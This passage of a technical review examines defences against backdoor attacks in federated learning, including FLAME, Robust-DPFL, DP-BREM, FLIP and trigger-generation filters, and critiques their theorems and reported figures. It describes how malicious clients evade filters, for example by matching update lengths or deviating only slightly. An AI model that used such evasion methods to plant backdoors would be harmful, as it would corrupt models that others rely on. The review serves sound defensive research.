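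Reversing the filters' decisions would not be a reliable remedy. In one non-iid setting, Krum, FLAME and FreqFed kept a larger share of the coordinated clients' updates than of honest ones, but this pattern disappeared when the data were divided differently. Discarding updates at random reduced attack success only slightly and reduced accuracy by more.

Another idea was to set a strict deadline for updates, because coordination takes time. By their estimate, an honest client with a fast connection needs about 5.9 seconds to train and send its update, and a coordinating client needs about 6.7 seconds. A limit of roughly six seconds could separate them if all devices and connections were equally fast. But times on real phones differ by far more than 0.8 seconds, so the deadline would mostly exclude people with slow phones.

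Adding strong noise at the server, on top of the clients' own, cut the attack's success rate from 99.91% to 42.45%. It also cut accuracy on the digits from 88.24% to 11.18%, about what a model would score by giving every image the same answer. The model can't learn from honest contributions that carry two layers of noise. The paper gives the server's ε as about 3.872 for the weak noise and 4.3 for the strong noise. Stronger noise means a smaller ε, so at least one of these values must be a misprint, and only the accuracy and attack success figures are usable.

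### A filter made for noisy updates

In *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), Qi, Wang and Huang tried to use the noise to help the server. Their clients clip their updates and add noise before sending them. In their experiments, a noisy honest update was about 100 times as long as the same update without noise. By the formula above, a similarity of 0.9 would shrink to 0.00009. That is smaller than the scatter, which is about 0.0003 for their network, ResNet-18, with its roughly 11 million parameters, so a pair of honest updates would look like two random vectors.

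The experiments used non-iid data from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset with 62 classes, and 15% of clients were malicious. When malicious clients followed the protocol, the attack succeeded only 3% to 17% of the time. Leaving out just the noise barely helped them on MNIST and FEMNIST. But when they also ignored the clipping bound and matched the length of the honest clients' noisy updates, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on all three datasets. A length limit wouldn't single out these updates, and Krum would favour them because they resemble each other.

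The defence, Robust-DPFL, relies on a different property. Random noise has positive and negative entries that nearly cancel when the server averages them over all parameters. The entries of a real update are correlated and usually leave a small remainder, which grows with the length of the update. So the server does the following in each round:

1. It averages all the entries of each update and ignores the sign of the result.
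2. It sorts these scores into two groups with k-means.
3. It discards the group with the higher scores and averages the updates in the other.

This test is sensitive because the model has so many parameters. Suppose a noiseless update and a noise vector have the same length, and the update has a cosine similarity of 0.01 with the vector whose entries are all 1. In a model with 11 million parameters, the average entry of the update would be about 33 times as large as the average entry of typical noise.

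Qi and colleagues compared the rule with older defences. Each cell shows accuracy, then attack success, in percent. A perfect filter removes every malicious update and no honest ones.

| Defence | MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 92 / 100 | 50 / 98 | 10 / 100 |
| Clipping at the server | 86 / 67 | 47 / 91 | 10 / 100 |
| Median | 79 / 18 | 29 / 62 | 10 / 100 |
| Krum | 10 / 83 | 5 / 100 | 10 / 33 |
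| Robust-DPFL | 97 / 0.4 | 77 / 2.5 | 33 / 1.6 |
| Perfect filter | 98 / 0.2 | 79 / 2.7 | 37 / 4.5 |

Robust-DPFL performed nearly as well as the perfect filter on every dataset. Accuracy was also poor with the older defences, partly because a rule like Krum applies a single noisy update instead of averaging several to reduce the noise.

The rule works well against malicious clients that skip the noise, send long updates, and leave a larger average than honest clients do. It may miss a malicious client that adds the required noise, or one that knows the rule and controls its average. Clipping and noise limited the obedient attackers in these experiments, but at ε = 5 the obedient attackers of Li and colleagues succeeded 97% of the time without a filter. Noise therefore can't be relied on to stop the attackers that the rule misses. Like Auror, the rule also discards honest updates in rounds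 with no malicious clients.

The privacy guarantee was also weak. Qi and colleagues use Rényi differential privacy, a variant of ordinary differential privacy, with order 1.2 and ε = 5. For plain Gaussian noise, a standard conversion gives an ordinary ε of about 18 at δ = 0.00001. Stronger noise lowered accuracy and made the filter slightly less effective.

### Noise after the robust step

*DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) avoids the masking problem by adding the noise last. It is designed for a small group of organisations, such as hospitals, that want to protect each patient's record, so it guarantees privacy at the sample level.

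Adding the noise last creates another difficulty, because the amount needed depends on how far one record can move the result. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Changing one of them by at most 1 can move the average by 0.2 but the median by 1, so a private median needs five times as much noise. Having more numbers reduces the sensitivity of the average but not of the median. Gu and colleagues therefore adapted learning from history, an earlier robust method that still computes an average.

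Each client keeps a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

new momentum = (1 − β) · current gradient + β · old momentum.

With β = 0.9, independent random variation shrinks to about 23% of its original size, while a push that a malicious client repeats every round keeps its full strength. Small manipulations that the server could not notice in one round therefore become more visible over time. The server measures how far each client's momentum mᵢ lies from the previous global momentum M, clips that difference to a bound S, and adds noise to the sum:

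new M = M + (1/n) · [clip(m₁ − M, S) + … + clip(mₙ − M, S) + noise].

The clients also clip the gradient of every training example, as in DP-SGD, and that bound determines how much noise the server needs.

The convergence analysis shows why the order matters. Let k be the number of malicious clients, ρ the random variation among honest gradients and σ the noise scale. Leaving out constants and the terms that both methods share, the error bound grows with

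(ρ + σ√d) · √(1 + k) if clients add the noise before the robust step,

ρ · √(1 + k + σ√d) if the server adds it afterwards.

For ρ = 1, σ√d = 10 and k = 8, the first expression is 33 and the second is 4.4, compared with 3 without noise. Noise added by clients multiplies the damage that malicious clients can do, whereas noise added by the server only adds to it under the square root. The analysis assumes that honest clients are identically distributed, which is rarely true of real organisations.

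The experiments, which used non-iid data, were consistent with this. With ε = 3 on MNIST and ε = 4 on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, DP-BREM was about as accurate as ordinary private training when there was no attack, and it lost the least accuracy of the methods tested as the share of malicious clients grew. The same robust method was much less accurate when clients added the noise themselves.

Gu and colleagues tested attacks meant to ruin the model, not to plant a backdoor, and measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether DP-BREM would stop a backdoor. However, accuracy under attack depended heavily on the bound S. On FEMNIST with 20% malicious clients, a bound of 0.5 gave 55% accuracy under one attack but 6% under another, while a bound of 2 gave 48% and 44%. Without an attack, both bounds gave about 62%, so a server couldn't have chosen between them by testing on honest clients.

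DP-BREM also needs a server that clients trust with their momentum. A second version, DP-BREM+, removes this requirement with cryptography. Clients use an existing protocol called EIFFeL to prove that their clipped differences are no longer than S. They also generate the noise jointly, so that nobody knows or controls it. If each client contributed its own share of noise, a malicious client could submit anything it liked as noise. Each client's computation and communication grow with the product of the number of clients, the number of malicious clients to be tolerated and the size of the model. That may be acceptable for a few dozen hospitals but hardly for thousands of phones. Gu and colleagues did not run the cryptographic version in their accuracy experiments, on the grounds that it computes the same result.

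## How does FLAME reduce the noise it needs, and does its argument hold?

FLAME filters and clips the updates before it adds noise, so the noise only has to counter malicious updates that stay close to the honest ones. In most of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, this removed backdoors with little loss of accuracy. They also present a theorem about how much noise is enough, but it doesn't explain why the defence worked.

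### The algorithm

In each round the server takes these steps:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of local models.
2. It groups the models with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for regions where points lie close together. It keeps one group, which must contain at least n/2 + 1 of the n models, and rejects the rest.
3. It measures the length of all n updates, including the rejected ones, and takes the median as the clipping bound S.
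4. It scales down every accepted update longer than S.
5. It averages the accepted updates with equal weights and adds the average to the global model.
6. It adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, with σ = λS, where λ is a fixed factor.

HDBSCAN joins the closest models first and then merges the groups. Every group that contains more than half of the models is a candidate, and the algorithm picks the one with the most even density. One candidate contains all the models, so the server doesn't have to reject any when there is no attack, though it can reject almost half of them.

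Nguyen and colleagues say that enlarging an update doesn't change the cosine distances, but it generally does, because step 1 compares whole models. When the updates uᵢ and uⱼ are short compared with the global model G, the cosine distance between the two local models is roughly

‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² / (2‖G‖²),

counting only differences at right angles to G. The filter therefore responds to length as well as direction, which helps the defence, because a greatly enlarged update can stand out.

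Because the bound S is the median update length, it shrinks as honest updates get shorter during training, and so does the noise. A fixed bound did much worse on smart-home traffic (IoT-Traffic). Setting S to 0.5 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 0%, while at S = 10 the attack always succeeded once at least 35% of the malicious clients' data was poisoned.

Nguyen and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the median as a bound that the attacker can't influence. Suppose 40 of 100 clients are malicious. If they all send very long updates, the median lies between the 50th and 51st shortest of the 60 honest updates, and if they all send very short ones, it lies between the 10th and 11th. The attacker can't push S outside the range of honest update lengths, but can move it a long way within that range, which also changes the amount of noise.

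### Why the filter can let some malicious updates through

FLAME's filter only has to remove the most damaging malicious models, which tend to be the ones that differ most in direction from the honest majority.

Filtering out updates that point in unusual directions should reduce the noise needed. An update of length 1 that points 60° away from the honest average has a component of 0.87 at right angles to that average, and the attacker can use this component for the backdoor. At 10°, the component is only 0.17. If the filter removes the first update and misses the second, the noise only has to mask the smaller component. Real honest updates also differ from each other in direction, so the attacker has more freedom to deviate than this example suggests.

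Some of the published figures on the filter are easy to misread. Nguyen and colleagues use "true positive rate" for the share of *rejected* models that were malicious, which most researchers call precision. The usual true positive rate is the share of malicious models that the filter rejects. Their "true negative rate" is likewise the share of *accepted* models that were honest.

The filter's "true positive rate" against the constrain-and-scale attack on Reddit was 22.2%, for example. This doesn't mean that most malicious models got through, since every accepted model was honest. It means that the server rejected 3.5 honest models for each malicious one. On IoT-Traffic, 59.5% of the rejected models were malicious, and again all accepted models were honest. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 23.8%, and 13.8% of the accepted models were malicious. (The CIFAR-10 figures don't fit the stated setup of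 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. In a single round they would imply 62 rejections, while FLAME can reject at most 49.)

Rejecting honest updates didn't slow training much. In tests without an attacker on six types of smart-home device, the model needed 1.67 extra rounds on average, and at most four, to reach 99% of its normal accuracy.

### How much noise the first two steps save

To measure the reduction in noise, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the smallest σ that removed every backdoor on IoT-Traffic. The server drew 100 clients per round, 40 of them malicious. Each cell shows attack success, then main-task accuracy, in percent.

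| σ | Noise alone | Filtering, then noise | Filtering and clipping, then noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

With noise alone, the server needed σ = 0.10 to remove the backdoor, and accuracy fell to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, σ = 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

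FLAME does reduce the noise, but the experiment doesn't show that the remaining noise had any effect. It didn't test any σ below 0.01, including zero. In another experiment on IoT-Traffic, the filter accepted only honest models whenever malicious clients were in the minority. If the same happened here, the filter had already removed the whole attack. Nguyen and colleagues also don't explain why, at σ = 0.01, filtering lowered accuracy from 100% to 80.5% and clipping brought it back to 100%, although the amount of noise was the same in all three cases.

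### Results against different attacks

FLAME reduced the success rate of the constrain-and-scale attack to 0% on all three main datasets. Accuracy was 22.3% on Reddit, 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on IoT-Traffic, within 0.4 percentage points of a model trained with no attack and no defence. None of the other defences compared did this on every dataset.

The results were slightly less clear-cut for three other attacks on CIFAR-10. In the distributed attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. In the projected attack, a malicious client keeps its model within a set distance of the global model. All values are percentages.

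| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLAME | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed trigger | 93.8 | 3.2 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| Edge-case inputs | 42.8 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| Projected training | 56.1 | 0.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |

Baseline accuracy varies between attacks because Nguyen and colleagues copied each attack's settings from its original publication. FLAME lowered accuracy by five points in the edge-case test and almost four in the projected one, so their description of the loss as negligible fits the constrain-and-scale attack better than these two.

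The FLAME paper also tests several ways of evading the defense. Planting up to eight backdoors at once didn't help an attacker who controlled 40 of 100 clients, and neither did adding noise to the malicious models.

The most informative test is the alignment attack, in which 80 of 200 clients varied their share of poisoned data to get past the filter. Using all of FLAME instead of the filter alone cut attack success from 100% to 0% and raised accuracy from 92% to 100%.

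The filter hardly improved in the full version. Only 5.68% of the models it rejected were malicious, and only a third of those it accepted were honest. Given the number of clients, these figures imply that the server rejected about 88 models, five of them malicious, and averaged roughly 75 malicious models with 37 honest ones. Clipping and noise must therefore have stopped the attack. Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise, but they didn't test them separately.

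A test with very non-iid CIFAR-10 data supports the same conclusion. The filter no longer detected the malicious models, but attack success stayed at 0%, and accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. The test covers a single training round on a nearly finished model, so it doesn't show what would happen over a whole training run.

The details of the three steps also seem to matter. Nguyen and colleagues tested a simpler version that used k-means clustering, a fixed clipping bound (S = 1) and a fixed noise level (σ = 0.01). On CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was 51.9% and its accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME. They changed all three steps at once, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference.

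### The theorem

According to the theorem, a global model is "backdoor-free" if the server adds noise with

σ = λS, where λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

The formula for λ comes from the classical Gaussian mechanism, a standard way to make a computation differentially private. The mechanism requires the sensitivity Δ, the greatest distance the result can move when one element of the data changes. Adding noise with standard deviation σ = λΔ then gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy. FLAME uses S in place of Δ.

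The proof starts from the idea that differential privacy makes it hard to tell which of two datasets produced a model. If one dataset is clean and the other is poisoned, training on either should give nearly the same model, and the backdoor should disappear. Nguyen and colleagues then argue that noise in the global model is equivalent to noise in every local model, so a result about centralized training also applies to federated learning.

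The first step of FLAME's argument equates privacy with the absence of a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues call this a new definition of a backdoor-free model, but it doesn't include attack success, which is what a server operator cares about. It also relies on a guarantee for datasets that differ in one element, while a poisoned dataset may differ in thousands. Nguyen and colleagues note that the definition extends to k changed elements, but the factor in the guarantee then grows from e^ε to e^(kε), and their formula for λ doesn't contain k.

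For the link between privacy and backdoors they cite Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*. Du and colleagues studied training in one place, with n normal examples and c outliers, which could be poisoned examples. They proved that a private model's loss on an outlier exceeds its average loss on normal data by at least

T − 2 · [ξ + (e^ε − 1 + δ) · √(n ln(2/γ)/2) + e^(cε) − 1 + c·e^(cε)·δ],

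with probability at least 1 − γ. Here T is the smallest gap that an outlier must show under the best possible model, and ξ measures how far private training falls short of that model. A large gap means that the model hasn't learned to fit the outliers.

This bound is informative only for a very small ε. Du and colleagues scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1, so T is at most 1, and the bracket must stay below one half. The term e^(cε) − 1 alone requires cε to be below about 0.41. With 60,000 normal examples and 95% confidence, the square-root term requires ε to be below about 0.0015, even for a single outlier. The bound also describes a difference in loss, which can help find outliers, but it doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the trigger.

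Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They trained a network to reconstruct images of digits, with some images of letters mixed into the data, and used its reconstruction errors to pick out the letters. When letters made up 10% of the data, the score for finding them (the area under the precision-recall curve, at most 100) rose from 72 without noise to 97 with strong noise. When letters made up 0.1%, the same noise lowered the score from almost 100 to 90. Noise can stop a model from learning unusual examples, but the right amount depends on how many there are, which a federated server doesn't know.

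### Sensitivity and the missing n

Second, Nguyen and colleagues claim that malicious models with a large angle or length have high sensitivity, so removing or clipping them lets the server use less noise. They prove this only for linear models, in which the output is the product w · x of the parameters and the input. For neural networks they rely on experiments, and they acknowledge that a proof is an open problem even for centralized training.

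The linear proof, though, uses "sensitivity" in a different sense from differential privacy. It shows that changing the length or direction of w changes the output for a given x. In differential privacy, sensitivity measures how far changing an element of the training data can move the result, so it is a property of the training procedure, not of one finished model. Showing that a malicious model gives different outputs doesn't bound how far poisoned data can move the parameters.

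The last step is an approximation that doesn't hold. If each of n clients adds independent noise with scale λΔᵢ, where Δᵢ is the sensitivity of its model, the noise in the average has variance

λ² · (Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²)/n².

Nguyen and colleagues replace the sum of the squared sensitivities, divided by n², with S². If every sensitivity equals S, the sum is nS², so the exact value is S²/n. The derivation therefore calls for noise of λS/√n, but FLAME adds λS, which is √n times as much. With 100 clients, that is ten times as much.

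This mistake makes the defence safer because it leads to more noise, but it undermines the claim that the formula gives the smallest sufficient amount. The classical mechanism also requires a noise scale that doesn't depend on the data it protects. FLAME calculates S from the clients' updates and uses the same updates to decide which clients to reject, and the proof accounts for neither.

### What the value of ε means

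Even if the theorem were sound, it would guarantee little protection at the noise levels used in the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for IoT-Traffic and λ = 0.001 for images and Reddit. They call the corresponding ε values standard, but those values range from 395 to 4,191.

| | IoT-Traffic | CIFAR-10 | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| ε given by Nguyen and colleagues | 395 | 3,705 | 4,191 |
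| ε from their formula with δ = 0.00001 | 484 | 4,845 | 4,845 |
| Least ε that this noise can give | 5,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

An ε of 484 rules out almost nothing, since it allows one changed element to make a result up to e^484 (about 10^210) times as likely, and no probability can exceed 1. To bring ε just below 1 with the same formula, λ would have to be about 4.8, over 480 times the value for IoT-Traffic. Ten times the noise FLAME needed there had already cut accuracy to 87.6%.

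The true values are worse still, because the classical formula is valid only for ε below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that for larger ε, and any δ of practical interest, the noise must be at least

σ ≥ Δ/√(2ε).

With σ = λΔ, ε is therefore at least 1/(2λ²), which gives the last row of the table. The mistake is common. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) lists many publications that apply the classical formula to values for which it doesn't provide the stated privacy.

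These figures take the sensitivity to be S, as the theorem does. A calculation more generous to FLAME uses S/60, the most that one of 60 accepted clients can move the average. With λ = 0.01, the noise is then 0.6 times that shift, and Balle and Wang's exact condition gives an ε of about 8 per round with δ = 0.00001, which is a weak guarantee but not an absurd one. With λ = 0.001 and 80 accepted clients, ε would be at least 78. Both values of ε assume that one client can't change S or affect which other clients pass the filter, but in FLAME it can do both. They also cover only one malicious client in one round.

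### Why the defence may work anyway

The alignment attack failed, but the theorem does little to explain why. If 75 of 112 accepted models are malicious and push in the same direction, they can shift the average by up to 0.67S. The noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.01S, so the attackers' greatest possible shift is 67 times as large. By the logic of differential privacy, this noise can't hide the shift.

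One possible reason is the total length of the noise. The IoT-Traffic network has about 507,000 parameters, so adding noise of 0.01S to each gives a total length of about 7S, seven times the length of the longest update the server accepts. Such a large random change may erase a backdoor learned from lightly poisoned data, while honest clients restore performance on the main task in the next round. Clipping may also have weakened the attack before the server added the noise.

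In separate tests on images and IoT-Traffic, raising λ lowered both attack success and accuracy, so the noise seems to contribute. But *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reports an argument by Jagielski and Oprea that privacy itself isn't the defence, and that the robustness of private training may come from settings other than the noise. FLAME's results are compatible with that view. They show that its combined defences stopped certain attacks, but an attacker who trains the backdoor to withstand small random changes could still succeed.

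According to Fenaux and colleagues, FLAME's clustering handles updates with large angles, its clipping handles long updates, and its noise handles attacks by a few clients. They argue that many malicious clients can get past all three if each deviates only slightly. The arithmetic supports this. If k of L accepted updates are malicious, their greatest combined shift is kS/L, which exceeds the noise when k/L is larger than λ. With λ = 0.01, this happens when more than 1% of accepted updates are malicious.

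### What the server still has to assume

FLAME needs most clients to be honest in every round. Its filter depends on this, and the median length is guaranteed to fall within the range of honest clients' lengths only if they are the majority. In a test with exactly half of the clients malicious, the filter accepted every model.

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of participants, drawing between 60 and 90 of 100 clients in each round. Only 25 of the 100 were malicious, so they could never make up more than 42% of a round. Attack success was 0% in every round, but the test couldn't include malicious majorities, which occasionally arise when a server draws ten clients from a large population. FLAME also keeps no record of earlier rounds, so the server treats a client it has rejected many times like any other.

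The server must also see each model separately. FLAME's private version avoids this by using two servers, but it makes the comparison up to a thousand times slower. With 100 clients and the Reddit model, which has about 20 million parameters, one round took about six hours on two fast machines. A thousand rounds would take more than eight months. Nguyen and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because phones are often offline, which might be reasonable for a model that needs few rounds.

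Nor can FLAME rely on its filter when clients add privacy noise of their own, as Li and colleagues found.

### Later methods that filter first

*Defending against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Using Differential Privacy* (Tan, Li and Shin, 2025) keeps FLAME's order of steps but uses a different filter. The server tests each model for a side effect of backdoor training instead of comparing the models with each other. The method relies on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those the model normally handles.

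1. The server takes 800 unrelated images and gives them random labels from the main task. For a CIFAR-10 model, the images come from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes.
2. It trains the global model to reproduce these labels, with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters.
3. Clients train the model on their own data. Ordinary training gradually erases the false labels, while backdoor training tends to preserve them, because it also links unusual inputs to a chosen class.
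4. The server measures how well each returned model remembers the labels. If accuracy on any one label exceeds 95%, it rejects the model.
5. It averages the rest and adds noise according to FLAME's formula.

The test doesn't depend on malicious updates being longer than honest ones or pointing in a different direction. This is useful when data are very non-iid, as they were in the experiments. One of ten clients was malicious and poisoned the model for 250 rounds. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 12.6% with a pixel trigger (86.8% accuracy) and 9.3% with edge-case inputs (78.8% accuracy). On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, attack success was 7.4% with the pixel trigger (about 86% accuracy) and 3.1% with edge-case inputs (about 85% accuracy). Attack success on CIFAR-10 was similar with two other network designs.

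Tan and colleagues also compared noise alone with noise added after their filter, and found that the filter greatly reduced the noise needed to remove the backdoor. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding on IoT-Traffic. It is also better evidence for filtering first than the theorem, which Tan and colleagues adopt unchanged.

Their test was fairly mild. It used only one malicious client, a much smaller share than the 40% in FLAME's tests, and it measured attack success after the attacker had stopped, when honest training may already have weakened the backdoor. They also acknowledge that the filter may fail if the backdoor inputs look like normal members of the target class. An attacker who knows about the false labels might also try to make the malicious model unlearn them, which their experiments don't cover.

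A server can also reduce the noise it needs by lowering the clipping bound. Tan and colleagues describe Clip Norm Decay, a 2022 method that adjusts the bound during training for this purpose. Like FLAME's median, it takes advantage of honest updates getting shorter.

*FedSurrogate* (2026) addresses another drawback of filtering, which is that the server loses the updates it rejects. In each round it identifies the layers that best separate malicious from honest updates and compares the updates' directions in those layers. It then replaces the rejected updates with surrogates. This could matter for a filter like FLAME's, which rejected several honest models for every malicious one on the Reddit dataset.

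Fenaux and colleagues add a step after FLAME in which the server fine-tunes the combined model on a small set of clean data. They clip the gradients because the high learning rate otherwise destroyed the model. Fine-tuning can remove a weakly planted backdoor without much damage to the model, so it suits the small deviations that FLAME misses. It also moves the model towards correct answers, whereas noise disturbs both the backdoor and the main task.

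They tested this combination with 8 malicious clients out of 20 and an attacker who saw the honest updates in advance. Attack success was 13.7% on CIFAR-10, 12.6% when the CIFAR-10 data were non-iid, and 21.8% on handwritten digits. FLAME alone had failed on CIFAR-10 against two such clients. But the combination lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 74.9%, compared with 83% to 85% for attacked models without a defence. The server also needed 2,000 clean, labelled images, nearly as many as the average client held.

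## Can a defence look for the trigger instead?

A malicious client can keep its update as short as the honest ones and point it in almost the same direction. But the backdoor only works if the model responds to the trigger, and a defence can test for that response. Only the attacker knows the trigger, so some defences try to reconstruct it from the model. Others use test inputs on which backdoored models tend to behave oddly even without the trigger.

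### The smallest change that works

Trigger reconstruction became known through Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method by Bolun Wang and colleagues. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, describe the search and adapt it to federated learning. It looks for a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a pattern r. Stamping them on an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · r.

Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class c, an optimiser starts from random values and adjusts m and r to minimise

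L(f(G, x′), c) + α · ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model confidently assigns x′ to class c. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries, and α sets how strongly the search favours small masks.

Every model has some trigger of this kind, because a large enough patch from a cat photo makes the model classify most pictures as cats. Neural Cleanse therefore searches once per class and checks whether one class needs an unusually small trigger. Suppose nine of the ten classes in a digit model need masks totalling 60 to 90 pixels, and the tenth needs only 9. The tenth class is probably the attacker's target, and the reconstructed patch is a usable copy of the trigger.

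A small trigger doesn't prove that a model was attacked. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary models often have very small triggers too, and that trigger sizes don't match human intuition. For example, getting a model to classify a turtle as a bird can take a smaller patch than getting it to classify a cat as a dog.

The search also needs images, and in federated learning the clients hold them.

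### Honest clients that train against the trigger

In FLIP, the honest clients run the search:

1. Each honest client searches the global model it has received for triggers, using its own images.
2. It stamps these triggers on clean images but keeps the correct labels.
3. It trains on the ordinary and the stamped images together and sends its update as usual.
4. The server averages all updates, including the malicious ones.
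5. When someone uses the model, it gives no answer if its confidence is below a threshold (0.3 for digits and clothing, 0.4 for CIFAR-10).

This gives honest clients examples that work against the backdoor, which they normally lack.

The search takes a lot of computation. With ten classes there are 90 ways to turn one class into another, and with 100 classes there are 9,900. FLIP first runs one search per class to find the most promising pairs, and each client stores the result for the next time the server selects it. A client needs more than five images of each class to search a pair in both directions. Besides searching, clients train on 64 stamped images in every batch.

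Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP on non-iid data with ten clients in each round, four of them malicious. The attack began after the model had converged. Each cell shows attack success, then main-task accuracy, in percent.

| | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 / 98.7 | 100 / 80.4 | 84.7 / 77.8 |
| Krum | 0.1 / 97.6 | 20.0 / 73.2 | 18.8 / 40.3 |
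| Only rejecting uncertain inputs | 51.8 / 96.9 | 98.5 / 79.7 | 83.1 / 72.9 |
| Only training against triggers | 22.4 / 97.2 | 30.7 / 78.8 | 52.5 / 75.3 |
| FLIP (both) | 1.9 / 96.6 | 17.7 / 73.0 | 22.9 / 71.3 |

FLIP needs both the training and the threshold. Training against the triggers makes the model less confident about backdoored inputs, and the threshold then rejects many of them. But the training seems to lower confidence on ordinary inputs too. On clothing images, the threshold lowered accuracy by less than one point without the new training, but by almost six points with it.

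Zhang and colleagues write that all existing defences failed in this test, but their figures for Krum don't support that. Krum did better than FLIP on digits and about as well on clothing, and it failed on CIFAR-10 because it ruined accuracy. Against malicious clients that took part in only one round, almost every defence tested worked, and FLIP lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.1 points. FLAME is missing from the comparison, and Zhang and colleagues say they asked its developers for their settings several times and got no reply.

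FLIP works better the more closely the reconstructed trigger matches the real one. In the one-round attack on CIFAR-10, training against random patches left attack success at 81% or more. Training against reconstructed triggers lowered it to 7.8%, and using the real trigger would have lowered it to 2.6% with less harm to accuracy.

FLIP also has a theorem for a linear model trained by one honest and one malicious client. If no entry of the reconstructed trigger is too far from the real one, the model's loss on backdoored inputs will be at least as high as without the defence. A client can't check this condition without knowing the real trigger. A higher loss also doesn't guarantee that fewer inputs get the attacker's answer, although attack success fell from 64% to 5% in an experiment with this setup.

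### A server that generates its own images

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation*, move the search to the server and use no real images at all. They rely on two observations: models learn triggers faster than they learn ordinary classes, and a trigger changes a model's answer more strongly than ordinary features do. In each round the server does the following:

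1. It averages all the local models into a trial model and keeps the previous global model for comparison.
2. It trains a generator, a network that produces images, to make one image per class. The previous model should be undecided about this image, and the trial model should confidently assign it to the class. The image therefore shows what the model has just learned about that class.
3. It trains a second generator to separate triggers from ordinary new knowledge. Adding its image for class c to the images of other classes should make the trial model assign them to c. Subtracting it from the image for c should have the opposite effect.
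4. It shows these second images to each local model. If a model assigns one to its class with a confidence above 0.5, the server discards that model.
5. It averages the remaining models.

For the first generator, the loss for class c is

γ · (standard deviation of the previous model's class probabilities) + (1 − γ) · (1 − trial model's probability for c),

where γ balances the two aims. The standard deviation is zero when the previous model considers every class equally likely.

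In the main experiments, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious, the server sampled 10 clients per round, and the data were non-iid. Each cell again lists attack success first, then accuracy.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2 / 98.4 | 2.5 / 85.5 | 0.5 / 54.3 | 0.2 / 95.6 |
| Attack, no defence | 99.8 / 98.5 | 92.8 / 84.9 | 99.5 / 56.4 | 99.6 / 95.5 |
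| Attack, trigger generation | 0.3 / 98.6 | 2.5 / 85.5 | 0.7 / 55.0 | 0.1 / 95.5 |

With the defence, the model was almost indistinguishable from an unattacked one. The method doesn't need an honest majority, because the server tests each model separately. On digits with 80% malicious clients, attack success was 0.9% and accuracy was 93.8%. The loss of accuracy is unsurprising, since all ten clients would be malicious in about one round in ten, and a perfect filter would then leave nothing to average. The published version, *FilterFL* by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), repeats the claim about 80% malicious clients.

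The second generator is essential when clients' data differ. On very non-iid traffic-sign data, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without it and 0.5% with it. When data were evenly distributed, the defence still stopped the attack without the second generator, but it also discarded honest models, and accuracy fell from 96% to 86%.

The defence's success also depends on its confidence threshold. On very non-iid CIFAR-10 data, the attack success rate was 7% at a threshold of 0.5, 46% at 0.6 and 91% at 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 73% to 62%. Yang and colleagues chose 0.5 after seeing these results, but the operator of a real server doesn't know the attack success rate and can't tune the threshold that way.

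Noise from clients seems to interfere less with this method than with the filters that Li and colleagues tested. On digits with ε = 10, the method lowered attack success from 99.9% to 0.4% when malicious clients skipped the noise, and from 96.2% to 0.3% when they added it. The second result needs checking, because in that case the paper reports the same accuracy with and without the defence, to two decimal places, at every noise level. At ε = 5, accuracy was below 60% with or without the defence.

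Yang and colleagues assume that the previous global model is clean, and these experiments don't test what happens when it isn't. If a backdoor gets through once, the previous model already responds to the trigger. The method searches for images that this model classifies with low confidence, so it will tend to miss that trigger from then on.

In the digit experiments, malicious clients poisoned half their data and trained for ten passes, while honest clients trained for one. If a malicious client instead taught the model the backdoor a little at a time, its model might never reach a confidence of 0.5 on the generated image.

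### Reconstruction as a game

In *FedGame* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the server also reconstructs the trigger. The paper treats defence as a game in which attackers adapt to the server, and the server prepares for their best response. In the paper's experiments against such attackers, FedGame was much more robust than several existing defences.

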